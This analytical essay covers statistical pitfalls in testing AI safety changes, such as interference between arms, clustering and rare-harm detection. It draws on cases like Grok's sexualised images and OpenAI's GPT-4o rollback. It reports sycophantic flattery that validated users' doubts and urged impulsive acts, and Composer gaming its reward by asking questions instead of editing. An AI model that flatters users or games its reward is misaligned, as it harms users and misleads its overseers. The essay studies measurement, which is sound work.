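Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had requested, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these cases, which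 may have been consensual, lowers the share to 2.94%.

People can appear in these images without using Grok or even X. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to classify them, and it labeled about 23% as private individuals. This figure is rough because the model was right only 52% of the time in a check.

A company can miss the effect of a safety change if it counts victims instead of harmful outputs. Suppose X gave a perfect filter to half of its users and later asked all of them whether Grok had made a sexualised image of them. A filter on one person's account doesn't stop other people from requesting images of that person. Victims would be equally common in both groups, so the test would show no effect even though the filter had halved the number of images. Victims who don't use X would not appear in the test at all.

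X could avoid this by counting images according to who requested them, but imitation might still bias the result. If people copy what they see in public threads, a filter for half of the users would also leave the other half, the control group, with fewer examples to copy. They would then make fewer requests, and the test would understate the global effect. Fontana and colleagues did not measure imitation or resharing.

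The confirmed images came from 839 users, and the 170 who made more than one accounted for 56% of the total. Displacement after a new restriction would therefore depend heavily on what those 170 people did next.

The 3% figure can't show whether X's own restrictions worked. In January 2026 X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and announced technical barriers against editing real people into revealing clothing. All the data date from after those changes, and there is no comparable earlier sample.

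### Training both versions on the same data

Users can affect each other without contact if the company trains its models on their conversations. Suppose the filtered version refuses more often, and the company adds conversations from both arms to one training set. The next model may learn to refuse everyone more often, including users in the control arm.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. With an even split, and if data from each version help both arms equally, their model gives:

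bias ≈ *w*(γ₀ − γ₁)

Here γ₀ and γ₁ measure how useful the data from the old and new versions are for training, and *w* measures how strongly other users' data affect the model that a given user gets. The formula takes this form because both arms learn from the same mixture of data during the test, so any difference in quality between the two versions' data cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose a new version directly raises a score by 5 points but produces less informative data, which will lower the score by 3 points once everyone has the new version. The test shows a gain of 5 points, but the global effect is a gain of 2. If the new version produced better data, the test would understate its benefit.

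Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in a large recommender system whose operators had boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. In control countries where users had similar tastes to people in treated countries, users also began to view more recent content, as would be expected if data from the treated countries had changed recommendations elsewhere. But the comparison relies on differences before and after the change, and the researchers do not consider it fully rigorous evidence.

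The bias can even make the worse version perform better in the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers a "greedy" algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can settle on a poor option and never find a better one, so its losses grow in proportion to the time it runs. In a test with shared data, it learns from the competing algorithm's trials of other options without taking the losses from the bad ones. Its losses stop growing, and it outperforms its competitor. After the launch, it no longer has a competitor's trials to learn from. If the worse algorithm does badly because it experiments too much, the test still identifies the better algorithm.

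During a test, a safety filter could also benefit from data from the control arm. A filter that refuses every request in a category produces no examples of harmless requests that ended well. The company can get those examples from the control arm and use them to reduce false positives. After the launch, there is no control arm to provide new examples, and the filter may become less accurate than it was in the test.

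Some AI products retrain fast enough for users to affect one another within a single test. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release an update every five hours, so one group's reactions can alter the model that other people use later the same day. At one point Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because its reward system did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Cursor also runs A/B tests on Composer, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether both arms feed the same training run.

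Training each version only on its own users' data removes the bias but leaves each model with less to learn from. *BAFF* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, gives this as the reason companies are reluctant to stop training on pooled data, which it describes as standard practice. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a compromise in which each version's model uses all the data but gives more weight to examples that version was likely to produce.

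### Shared servers and review queues

Interference can occur through shared capacity, as it did when Netflix tested a cap on video bitrate, which limits how much data its videos use. The test suggested that the cap did not reduce network congestion. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) explains that capped and uncapped videos travelled over the same links, so the uncapped videos used the bandwidth that the cap freed, and congestion was similar in both arms. The cap did reduce congestion at full scale.

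An AI company's users also share its human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day. They would receive 900 a day if everyone had the old version, and 1,500 if everyone had a new version that flags more conversations. In an evenly split test, they receive 450 + 750 = 1,200 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. If cases from both arms wait in the same queue, waiting times are equal and the test shows no difference in delay. After a full launch, the backlog would grow by 500 a day, and an urgent report might wait for weeks.

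*Operational Dosage* (2024) analyses the same problem in trials of services with limited staff, and notes that such trials usually do not report the level of service people received. A company can at least record the length of its queue during a test and calculate how a full launch would change it.

Caches, which store computed results for reuse, can also let one arm affect the other. If both arms shared a cache of finished answers, a control user could receive an answer that the new version had produced. This would make the arms look more alike. Giving each arm its own cache would prevent this.

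### Testing for interference

The basic test is to change the share of users who have the new version and see whether outcomes change among users whose own version stayed the same. Companies often already have suitable data, because they tend to release a new version to a growing share of users. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one such rollout at LinkedIn, in which the measured benefit shrank as more users got the new version. The users were competing in a marketplace, so each one's advantage faded as competitors gained it too. When people imitate their friends, the measured effect usually grows instead.

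The table applies this idea to the invented filter, on a product with 10 million users and 10,000 harmful attempts a week. In this example, half of blocked attempts move to unfiltered accounts as long as any exist.

| Share of users with the filter | Successes per million filtered users | Successes per million unfiltered users | Apparent cut | Successes in the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
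| 0% | – | 1,000 | – | 10,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,044 | 81% | 9,600 |
| 50% | 200 | 1,400 | 86% | 8,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 4,600 | 96% | 6,400 |
| 100% | 200 | – | – | 2,000 |

Without interference, the third column would stay at 1,000. The increase to 1,400 and then 4,600 comes from attempts that were blocked elsewhere. Extrapolating from a partial rollout is therefore risky. The trend in the last column up to 90% coverage suggests about 6,000 successes at full coverage, but the true number is 2,000 because no unfiltered accounts remain. In practice, the change would probably be less abrupt, since unfiltered accounts would become harder to find as they became rarer.

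Small increases in the share are unlikely to reveal much. Raising it from 1% to 5% would increase successes among unfiltered users by less than 2%, and chance alone changes weekly counts of this size by about 1%. The counts would vary more if a few people made many of the attempts, as on X.

A larger difficulty is that other things change between the steps of a rollout. Han and colleagues offer two tests that handle this differently. One compares the gap between treated and control users at successive steps. It assumes that earlier steps have no lasting effect and that outside events change everyone's outcomes by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful for a filter. If a news story doubled the number of harmful attempts, successes per million would rise from 200 to 400 among filtered users and from 1,000 to 2,000 among unfiltered ones, so the gap would grow from 800 to 1,600 without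 any interference.

The other test does not need those assumptions. The company selects users whose version stayed the same and measures how much each user's outcome changed between two steps. It then checks whether the change was larger for users with more exposure to the new version, such as those with more friends who had received it. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, it randomly reshuffles the other users' assignments many times and repeats the calculation. If the real pattern is stronger than nearly all the reshuffled ones, interference is the likely explanation. The company has to guess who affects whom, and a bad guess makes the test less likely to detect interference but does not cause false alarms. A company can also avoid comparing different weeks by giving the new version to a different share of each group at the same time, as in the two-stage experiments on vaccines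 and job counselling.

Rollouts can also show whether shared training data has made the worse version look better in the test. Li and colleagues recommend tracking the average outcome across both arms as the apparently better version gets more users. If the average gets worse, that version is probably the worse one.

None of these tests can detect displacement to other products. If every blocked user switched to a competitor, the rate among unfiltered users would stay at 1,000 successes per million throughout the rollout. The company would correctly find no interference between its own users, but total harm might not have fallen.

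## What counts as one observation

Suppose the makers of the filter randomly assign users to one of two versions, and graders then mark one million replies to 50,000 of those users as harmful or harmless. The unit of assignment is whatever gets assigned to a version, here the user. The unit of measurement is whatever each outcome is recorded for, here the reply. The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one observation when the makers calculate uncertainty. It should also be the user, so this test has 50,000 observations, not a million.

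The unit of measurement can be smaller than the unit of assignment, but it can't be larger. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) points out that a larger unit would contain data from both versions. If the makers randomly assigned each message to a version, for example, most users would get a mixture of filtered and unfiltered replies, and nobody could credit a user's return the next day to either version.

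### From one message to the whole product

As a numerical example of the choice of unit, suppose the product has 10 million weekly users. Nine million are light users, who each have two conversations of five messages a week. The other million are heavy users, who each have six conversations of 35 messages a week. Some of the users are grouped into 100,000 company workspaces.

| Unit of assignment | Number | Effect it can reveal | Interference that remains |
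|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 300 million a week | Changing one reply at a given point in a chat | Earlier replies affect later ones |
| Conversation | 24 million a week | Using the new version for one chat | Users retry in another chat |
| User | 10 million | Changing one person's version while others' stay mixed | Other people's accounts, shared answers, shared training data |
| Workspace | 100,000 | Changing a whole team's version | Contact with people outside the team |
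| Region | 40 | Changing the version for nearly everyone in one place | Contact across borders, shared training data |
| Week | 52 a year | Changing everyone's version for a short time | Effects left over from earlier weeks |
| Product | 1 | The global effect, if there were anything to compare it with | Displacement to other products |

Randomising by message works for questions about wording but poorly for a filter, because a user who meets a refusal could repeat the request and get the old version.

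Randomising conversations gives each chat one version from start to finish. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of this kind on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in a study of more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Users could get a different version when they started a new conversation, but they kept the same one when they reopened an old conversation. This is a reasonable way to compare satisfaction with a single session, especially since most of these users had only one. With the filter, however, a user who is refused in one chat would have an even chance of getting the old version in the next.

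Information can also pass between a user's chats. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT consider warning signs from a person's earlier conversations. Better notes from one version can improve the other version's later replies.

Randomising users prevents both problems for anyone with a single account, though people can still affect one another. Developers who sell to businesses may have to randomise larger units, because some customers don't allow different versions within one organisation. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) discusses a test that randomised contracts, although the company was interested in revenue per user. Assigning versions by workspace also keeps colleagues who swap prompts on the same version, and assigning them by household does the same for a family that shares a device.

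More of the contact between users happens within a region, but there are only 40 regions. Using weeks instead puts all users on the same version at once, but this allows carryover, an effect of an earlier version that persists after the switch. For example, someone who learned to rephrase requests during a filtered week will still know how the week after.

Randomising larger units brings a test closer to measuring the global effect but leaves it with fewer units. Shekhar and Howard built a method for weighing this trade-off and tried it on public datasets after adding simulated interference. The method selected users as the unit for an advertising dataset, groups of users for one recommendation dataset and time periods for another.

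### The policy behind a reply

The makers could grade single replies and treat each as a small experiment of its own. But a safety fine-tune doesn't change one reply. It changes how the model responds to anything a user might write, at any point in a conversation. Fresh and Shin call such a rule a conversational policy, written π. It takes the conversation so far and produces the next message, or a set of possible messages with a probability for each. The effect of replacing an old policy π₀ with a new one π₁ is the average over users of:

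*Y*ᵢ(π₁) − *Y*ᵢ(π₀)

This estimand is the effect of replacing one system with another, which is what a developer needs to know at launch. It differs from the effect of a single message, which compares two possible replies to the same conversation.

Researchers can rarely measure the effect of a message from ordinary logs, because people who receive different replies have usually said different things beforehand. Suppose users who get a crisis hotline number fare worse the following week than users who don't. They got the number because they were already in distress, and that distress, rather than the number, probably explains the difference.

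Researchers can avoid this bias by randomising the reply at chosen points in a conversation. However, they learn the effect of the reply only at those points, and the same words can mean different things elsewhere. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a message expressing understanding sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronising after a string of dismissive ones. A developer also can't add up such effects to get the effect of the policy, because each changed reply changes what the user writes next.

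Some failures appear only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 110 people who talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks, a trend that a check of the first week's replies would have missed.

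A test that randomises policies averages over very different conversations, and it can't show which feature of the new policy made the difference. It also requires each policy to stay the same whatever other users do, and frequent retraining like Cursor's could break that condition.

### Many messages from one user

When a product's makers randomise users, all of a user's messages go into the same arm. If one person makes 200 harmful requests a week, a single random draw assigns all 200 to an arm. An analyst who treats them as 200 separate draws will underestimate how much the two arms can differ by chance. Chu and colleagues had 26,492 turns of conversation from the companion app Replika, but most came from a few very long transcripts. The mean conversation length was 564 turns and the median was 30, so they based their conversation-level analyses on the 47 conversations.

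Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, measured how often this mistake produces false positives. They randomly split Facebook users into groups that all used the same product, so any difference between the groups was due to chance, and repeated the comparison 500 times. A correct method should find a "significant" difference about 5% of the time. For clicks on search results, a method that treated every observation as independent found one nearly 50% of the time after two weeks of data. The error grew with the length of the test, because extra days mostly added observations of the same people.

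The simplest remedy is to add up each user's outcomes before the analysis. This gives one number per user, such as how many harmful replies the user received that week, so the standard error formula for an ordinary user-level test applies.

Analysts who prefer to keep individual messages in a regression can use cluster-robust standard errors. This method adds up each user's residuals (the gaps between the outcomes and the model's predictions) before squaring them, so a user whose residuals all have the same sign contributes much more uncertainty than one whose residuals cancel out. Bakshy and Eckles instead used the bootstrap, which recalculates the result hundreds of times with random weights on the data. When they gave all of a user's observations the same random weight, the false-positive rate returned to about 5%.

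That correction may not be enough if users also share something that responds to the treatment. In a simulation with advertisements that worked better under one version than the other, Bakshy and Eckles found that a 95% interval built this way contained the true value only 87.5% of the time. A jailbreak wording that thousands of users copy could cause the same problem in a test of the filter.

Rates such as harmful replies per message need one more step, because the number of messages varies between users too. Let *S*ᵢ be the number of harmful replies that user *i* received and *N*ᵢ the number of messages that user *i* sent. The rate for an arm with *K* users is:

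*R* = Σ*S*ᵢ / Σ*N*ᵢ

The delta method approximates the uncertainty of a ratio like this one by treating small changes in it as a straight line. For each user, calculate *D*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − *R* × *N*ᵢ, which is how many more harmful replies the user received than the overall rate would predict. Then:

SE(*R*) ≈ √(variance of *D*ᵢ / *K*) / (average messages per user)

Microsoft's testing platform uses the delta method every day. Deng and colleagues simulated datasets with 1,000 groups of very different sizes and found that the rate's standard deviation across datasets was 0.0090. The delta method estimated it at 0.0091, while treating all observations as independent gave 0.0052. An underestimate that large would raise a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 25%.

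Even with a correct standard error, the rate of harmful replies per message can be misleading. Suppose the old version gives 10 harmful replies in 1,000 messages. With the new version, users who meet refusals rephrase and try again, so there are 10 harmful replies in 1,250 messages. The rate has fallen from 10 to 8 per 1,000, but people have received just as many harmful replies. The number of messages people send can differ a good deal between versions. In the OpenHands tests, conversations with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages than conversations with Claude Sonnet 4. The makers should therefore report harmful replies per user as well as per message.

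### Averages over messages, conversations and users

An average rate can also depend on how much weight heavy users get. Suppose a new version does better in short chats and worse in long ones, so that light users get 4 fewer harmful replies per 1,000 messages and heavy users get 2 more.

| What gets equal weight | Heavy users' share of the weight | Average change per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
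| Each message | 70% | +0.2 |
| Each conversation | 25% | −2.5 |
| Each user | 10% | −3.4 |

The same data show a slight worsening or a clear improvement depending on what counts as one observation, and all three figures are correct. Weighting messages equally is appropriate if the makers care about the total number of harmful replies. Weighting users equally shows what happens to a typical person, but it can hide harm to the tenth of users who rely on the product most. The makers should choose the weighting before they see the results, because it is part of the estimand.

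Statistical software sometimes determines how much weight each group gets without the analyst choosing it. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, the true average over all observations was 0.667. A mixed-effects model, a common method for grouped data, gave 0.547 because it gave the large groups too little weight. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) warn of the same problem in medical trials, where the average effect per patient and the average effect per hospital can differ.

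Published figures on rare harms also depend on whether the unit is a user or a message. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because one message among many is enough to count a person. A change that halved such messages from each affected person might therefore leave the share of users unchanged. OpenAI's figures for suicide can't be compared this way because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

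### How much information 40 regions contain

If the makers randomise by region to keep people who affect one another together, each region becomes a cluster, a group of users who all get the same version. Users in one region share a language, news and local habits, so they tend to resemble one another. Data from ten million users in 40 regions therefore contains less information than data from ten million unrelated users.

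To see how much less, split the variation in an outcome into two parts. *B* is the variance between regions, and *W* is the variance between users in the same region. The intracluster correlation is the share that lies between regions:

ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Now take the average outcome in a region with *m* users. The personal differences mostly cancel out, leaving a variance of *W*/*m*. The regional difference doesn't cancel, because everyone in the region shares it, so the region's average has a variance of *B* + *W*/*m*. With *K* regions, the overall average has a variance of (*B* + *W*/*m*)/*K*. If all *Km* users were independent, the variance would be (*B* + *W*)/(*Km*). Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

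design effect = (*mB* + *W*) / (*B* + *W*) = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the invented product, *m* is 250,000. Even if differences between regions account for only a thousandth of the variation, the design effect is 1 + 249,999 × 0.001, or about 251. The 10 million users then provide only as much information as about 40,000 independent users (10 million / 251).

Suppose 5% of users report a bad answer each week, and the makers put 20 regions in each arm. If they treated all users as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 0.014 percentage points for the difference. The correct standard error is 0.22 points, about 16 times as large (√251). A difference of 0.2 points could easily arise by chance, but the wrong calculation would place it 14 standard errors from zero.

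Adding users to the same regions provides little extra information. With 500,000 users in each region, the design effect rises to about 501, so 20 million users still provide only as much information as about 40,000 independent users. Splitting the original 10 million users into 80 regions would double the effective sample size to nearly 80,000 if ρ stayed the same, but smaller regions would have more contact across their borders.

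The result is very sensitive to ρ, which the makers have to estimate from past data. At ρ = 0.0001, the 10 million users provide as much information as about 385,000 independent users, and at ρ = 0.01, only about 4,000. The formula also assumes that regions are the same size and have equal variation inside them, which Deng and colleagues consider unrealistic. For unequal regions, the makers can apply the delta method to each region's totals instead of each user's.

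### Laws that never existed

Weekly measurements of the same region are not independent observations, because each region is assigned only once and an unusual region tends to stay unusual from week to week. If 20 regions receive the filter and 20 don't, a year of data contains 2,080 region-weeks but only 40 assigned regions.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed how misleading such data can be. Differences-in-differences compares the change over time in places that adopt a law with the change in places that don't. They took US survey data on women's wages in 50 states over 21 years, including about 540,000 women with earnings. They then invented laws, each applying to 25 randomly chosen states from a randomly chosen year onwards. Because none of these laws existed, a correct test should have found a significant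 effect about 5% of the time.

| Invented law and method of analysis | False positives |
|---|---|
| Permanent law, each woman counted as independent | 67.5% |
| Permanent law, allowing for similarity between women in the same state and year | 44% |
| Permanent law, each state's whole history kept together | 6.5% |
| Law that switched on and off at random, each state-year counted as independent | 5% |

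A state with high wages one year tended to have high wages the next, with a correlation of 0.51, so allowing for similarity within a single year fixed only part of the problem. The false effects were also believable in size, averaging about 2% of wages.

The law that switched on and off at random shows that the persistent wages alone didn't cause the problem. Its status in one year didn't predict its status in the next, so each year brought a new assignment. When a law started once and stayed in force, the later years added little new information about its effect. A product team that launches the filter once is in a similar position, whereas switching it on or off at random each week would give the team a new assignment each week.

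The problem was smaller for outcomes that persisted less, but the false-positive rate was still 26.5% for hours worked, where the correlation between successive years was only 0.15. The rate was also lower with fewer years of data, at 15% for wages over seven years. Bertrand and colleagues found that averaging each state's data into one figure before the law and one after it worked well even with ten states, as long as the test allowed for the small number of states. Of 65 published papers at risk of such false positives, only five tried to correct for them, and four of those used a method that did little.

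### One product, changed once

If the makers launch the filter everywhere on one day, the whole product is a single treated cluster. The variance of its average outcome is *B* + *W*/*m*, where *B* now measures how much the product's results vary from period to period for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as news, holidays and other updates. Adding users shrinks *W*/*m* towards zero but does not change *B*.

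Suppose the share of users who report a bad answer normally moves by about 0.3 percentage points from month to month, and that it falls by 0.3 points in the month after the launch. With 10 million users, the sampling error in that difference is only about 0.01 points, so an analyst who counted users would report an effect 30 standard errors from zero, even though a change of that size is ordinary for the product. With 100 million users, the sampling error would shrink to 0.003 points, but the normal monthly variation would still be about 0.3 points. A change to all of ChatGPT is a change to one product, even though Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put its audience at more than 800 million people a week.

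Comparing the product with an unfiltered competitor over the same months would account for news and holidays that affect both, but it would leave only one cluster in each arm. Any difference could come from the filter or from anything else that distinguishes the two companies. Medical researchers regard this design as a serious error. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticised a trial in Thailand that gave a depression treatment to one group of older adults and compared them with one other group. The trial could not separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the groups, and the critics asked for it to be relabelled a quasi-experiment, a study without proper randomisation.

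The makers have to estimate *B* from the product's earlier history or from similar products, because the launch itself provides no estimate. They then have to argue that the weeks around the launch would have been similar to those cases without the launch.

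## What measurements on individual users miss

A test can measure the wrong thing about its users even if it counts them correctly. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They liked it, so the company launched it for everyone. Four days after the launch began, OpenAI was withdrawing the update because the model had started flattering users.

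### Approval and the GPT‑4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI ran automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by experienced staff, then a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The A/B results were good, as were most of the automated test results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people with the new version were also more likely to come back daily.

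Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries otherwise, describing a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up to discuss the problem. In either account, OpenAI trusted its good numbers over a few people's impressions.

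The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. An A/B test with the March version as its control could have shown only how much more sycophantic the April version was.

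OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to run sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and publicly announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI may have been right to run its test on individual users but wrong in what it measured. Flattery is visible in a single reply, so graders could have compared samples of replies from the two arms, much as the *SAGE* team checked its mental-health chatbot. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Thumbs ratings were an especially weak check because OpenAI had just used them as a reward in training, and a model trained to get approval will probably get it in a test too.

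Anthropic's users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, but a rating collected at the end of the chat would have missed that regret.

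The other reading is that a short user-level test could not have shown the effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Scale may matter too. Someone who is told their business idea is brilliant may enjoy it until their friends post screenshots of the same praise for worse ideas. In a small test, hardly anyone can make that comparison. But the complaints after the launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show whether the average user's approval fell.

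An experiment with a more suitable outcome helps choose between the two readings. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. People found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, but its users ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. A company that chose by user approval would have launched the sycophantic version, even though it left people less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral one did.

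That was an ordinary user-level experiment, and it found the effect because the researchers asked about life outside the chat. We can't conclude much from the size of the difference because it came from an exploratory measure. Still, OpenAI seems more likely to have missed the flattery because it used the wrong measure than because its test was short. The short test better explains why the company would have missed any harm that built up afterwards, and most of the promised changes do not address that.

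### Harms too rare for the test

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. There were surely more cases than the reporters and their colleagues could find, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A test on 1% of users would have included, on average, about 0.5 of the known cases.

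To see how many users a test needs, let *p*₀ be the share of people harmed under the old version and *p*₁ the share under the new one. With *n* users in each arm, the usual standard error of the difference becomes:

SE = √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/*n*)

A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting *p*₀ − *p*₁ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for *n* gives:

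*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

| Share harmed under the old version | Fall to detect | Users needed per arm | Expected cases in the old arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 35 million | 353 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 4.7 million | 47 |
| 0.15% | 20% | 235,000 | 353 |
| 0.15% | 5% | 4.1 million | 6,100 |

Detecting a 20% fall takes about 353 cases in the old arm (last column), however many users it takes to find them. Restricting the test to people at high risk therefore means it needs fewer users, but doesn't add any cases.

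The invented product has 10 million users, or 5 million per arm. If its filter cuts a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users by 20%, the makers should expect 50 cases in one arm and 40 in the other. They would have about an 18% chance of a significant result, and would otherwise conclude that the filter has no detectable effect. A significant result requires a gap of at least 19 cases when the true gap is 10, so it would lead them to think the filter works about twice as well as it does.

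Running the test for seven weeks would supply enough cases if new ones appeared at the same rate each week, but it would help much less if the same few people came to harm repeatedly. A product with 800 million weekly users could find 35 million for each arm, but an experiment on 70 million people is no longer a small test before launch.

Companies usually count something more common instead. Flattery itself is a good candidate. If 10% of users got a sycophantic reply under the old version and 15% under the new one, about 680 users per arm would be enough to detect the difference. Sharma and colleagues took a similar approach with 1.5 million Claude conversations, mostly measuring the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Even so, the most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than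 one in 1,000 conversations.

The substitute measure is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. Suppose a new version halves the number of people who get mildly flattering replies, but the few who are becoming delusional find ways to keep the model agreeing with them. The test would correctly show a large improvement, but hospital admissions would not change.

### A detector with more false alarms than cases

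Nobody can read every conversation, so a company that counts rare harms needs an automated detector. The detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.07% of the invented product's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimated this rate for ChatGPT, where Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that it amounts to 560,000 people. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, both of which are made up and fairly generous.

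| | Users with signs | Users without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,600 | 9,993 | 15,593 |
| Not flagged | 1,400 | 9,983,007 | 9,984,407 |
| Total | 7,000 | 9,993,000 | 10,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one healthy user in 1,000, but there are so many healthy users that 64% of its flags are false. About 45% of its flags would be false at a true rate of 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

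If the makers know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Write *q* for the share of users flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from real cases and from false alarms, so *q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives the true share:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here *q* is 0.156%, and the formula returns 0.07%. But this result depends heavily on the specificity. The makers would get 0.13% if they believed it was 99.95% and 0.007% if they believed it was 99.85%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points can nearly double the answer or cut it by about nine-tenths.

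It is safer to have clinicians review a sample of the flagged users and count how many flags are correct. With a sample of 1,000, the makers would know the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are harder to measure because they make up only about one in 7,100 unflagged users, so finding 100 of them would mean reading the chats of about 710,000 unflagged people.

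A detector's errors matter less in a comparison between two arms, provided it makes the same errors in both. The false alarms then cancel out of the difference, but they still add noise and make the percentage change look smaller. A true 20% fall, from 0.07% to 0.056%, would look like a 7% fall in flagged users. The test would need about 1.9 million users per arm, compared with about 500,000 if the makers could see the real cases.

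OpenAI's estimates from real traffic count undesired replies rather than people. The company estimates that these replies fell by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations, 65% in conversations about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance.

There is good evidence that the replies changed in the intended direction. The clinicians who compared the model with GPT‑4o reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that undesired replies fell by 39% for mental health to 52% for suicide. The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time, which isn't much for a yes-or-no judgement, where random answers would agree half the time. But this kind of disagreement usually makes a real improvement look smaller, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

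The scores on OpenAI's own test conversations call for more caution. On its new mental health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to over 92%. OpenAI notes that it built the new tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Some of the rise could come from choosing cases this way. If two equally good models each fail 10% of cases independently, the second will pass about 90% of the cases the first fails. The estimates from real traffic avoid this problem. But for both the traffic estimates and the tests, OpenAI measured performance with the same guidelines it used to teach the model, so a model that had learned to satisfy the guidelines only in form would also score well.

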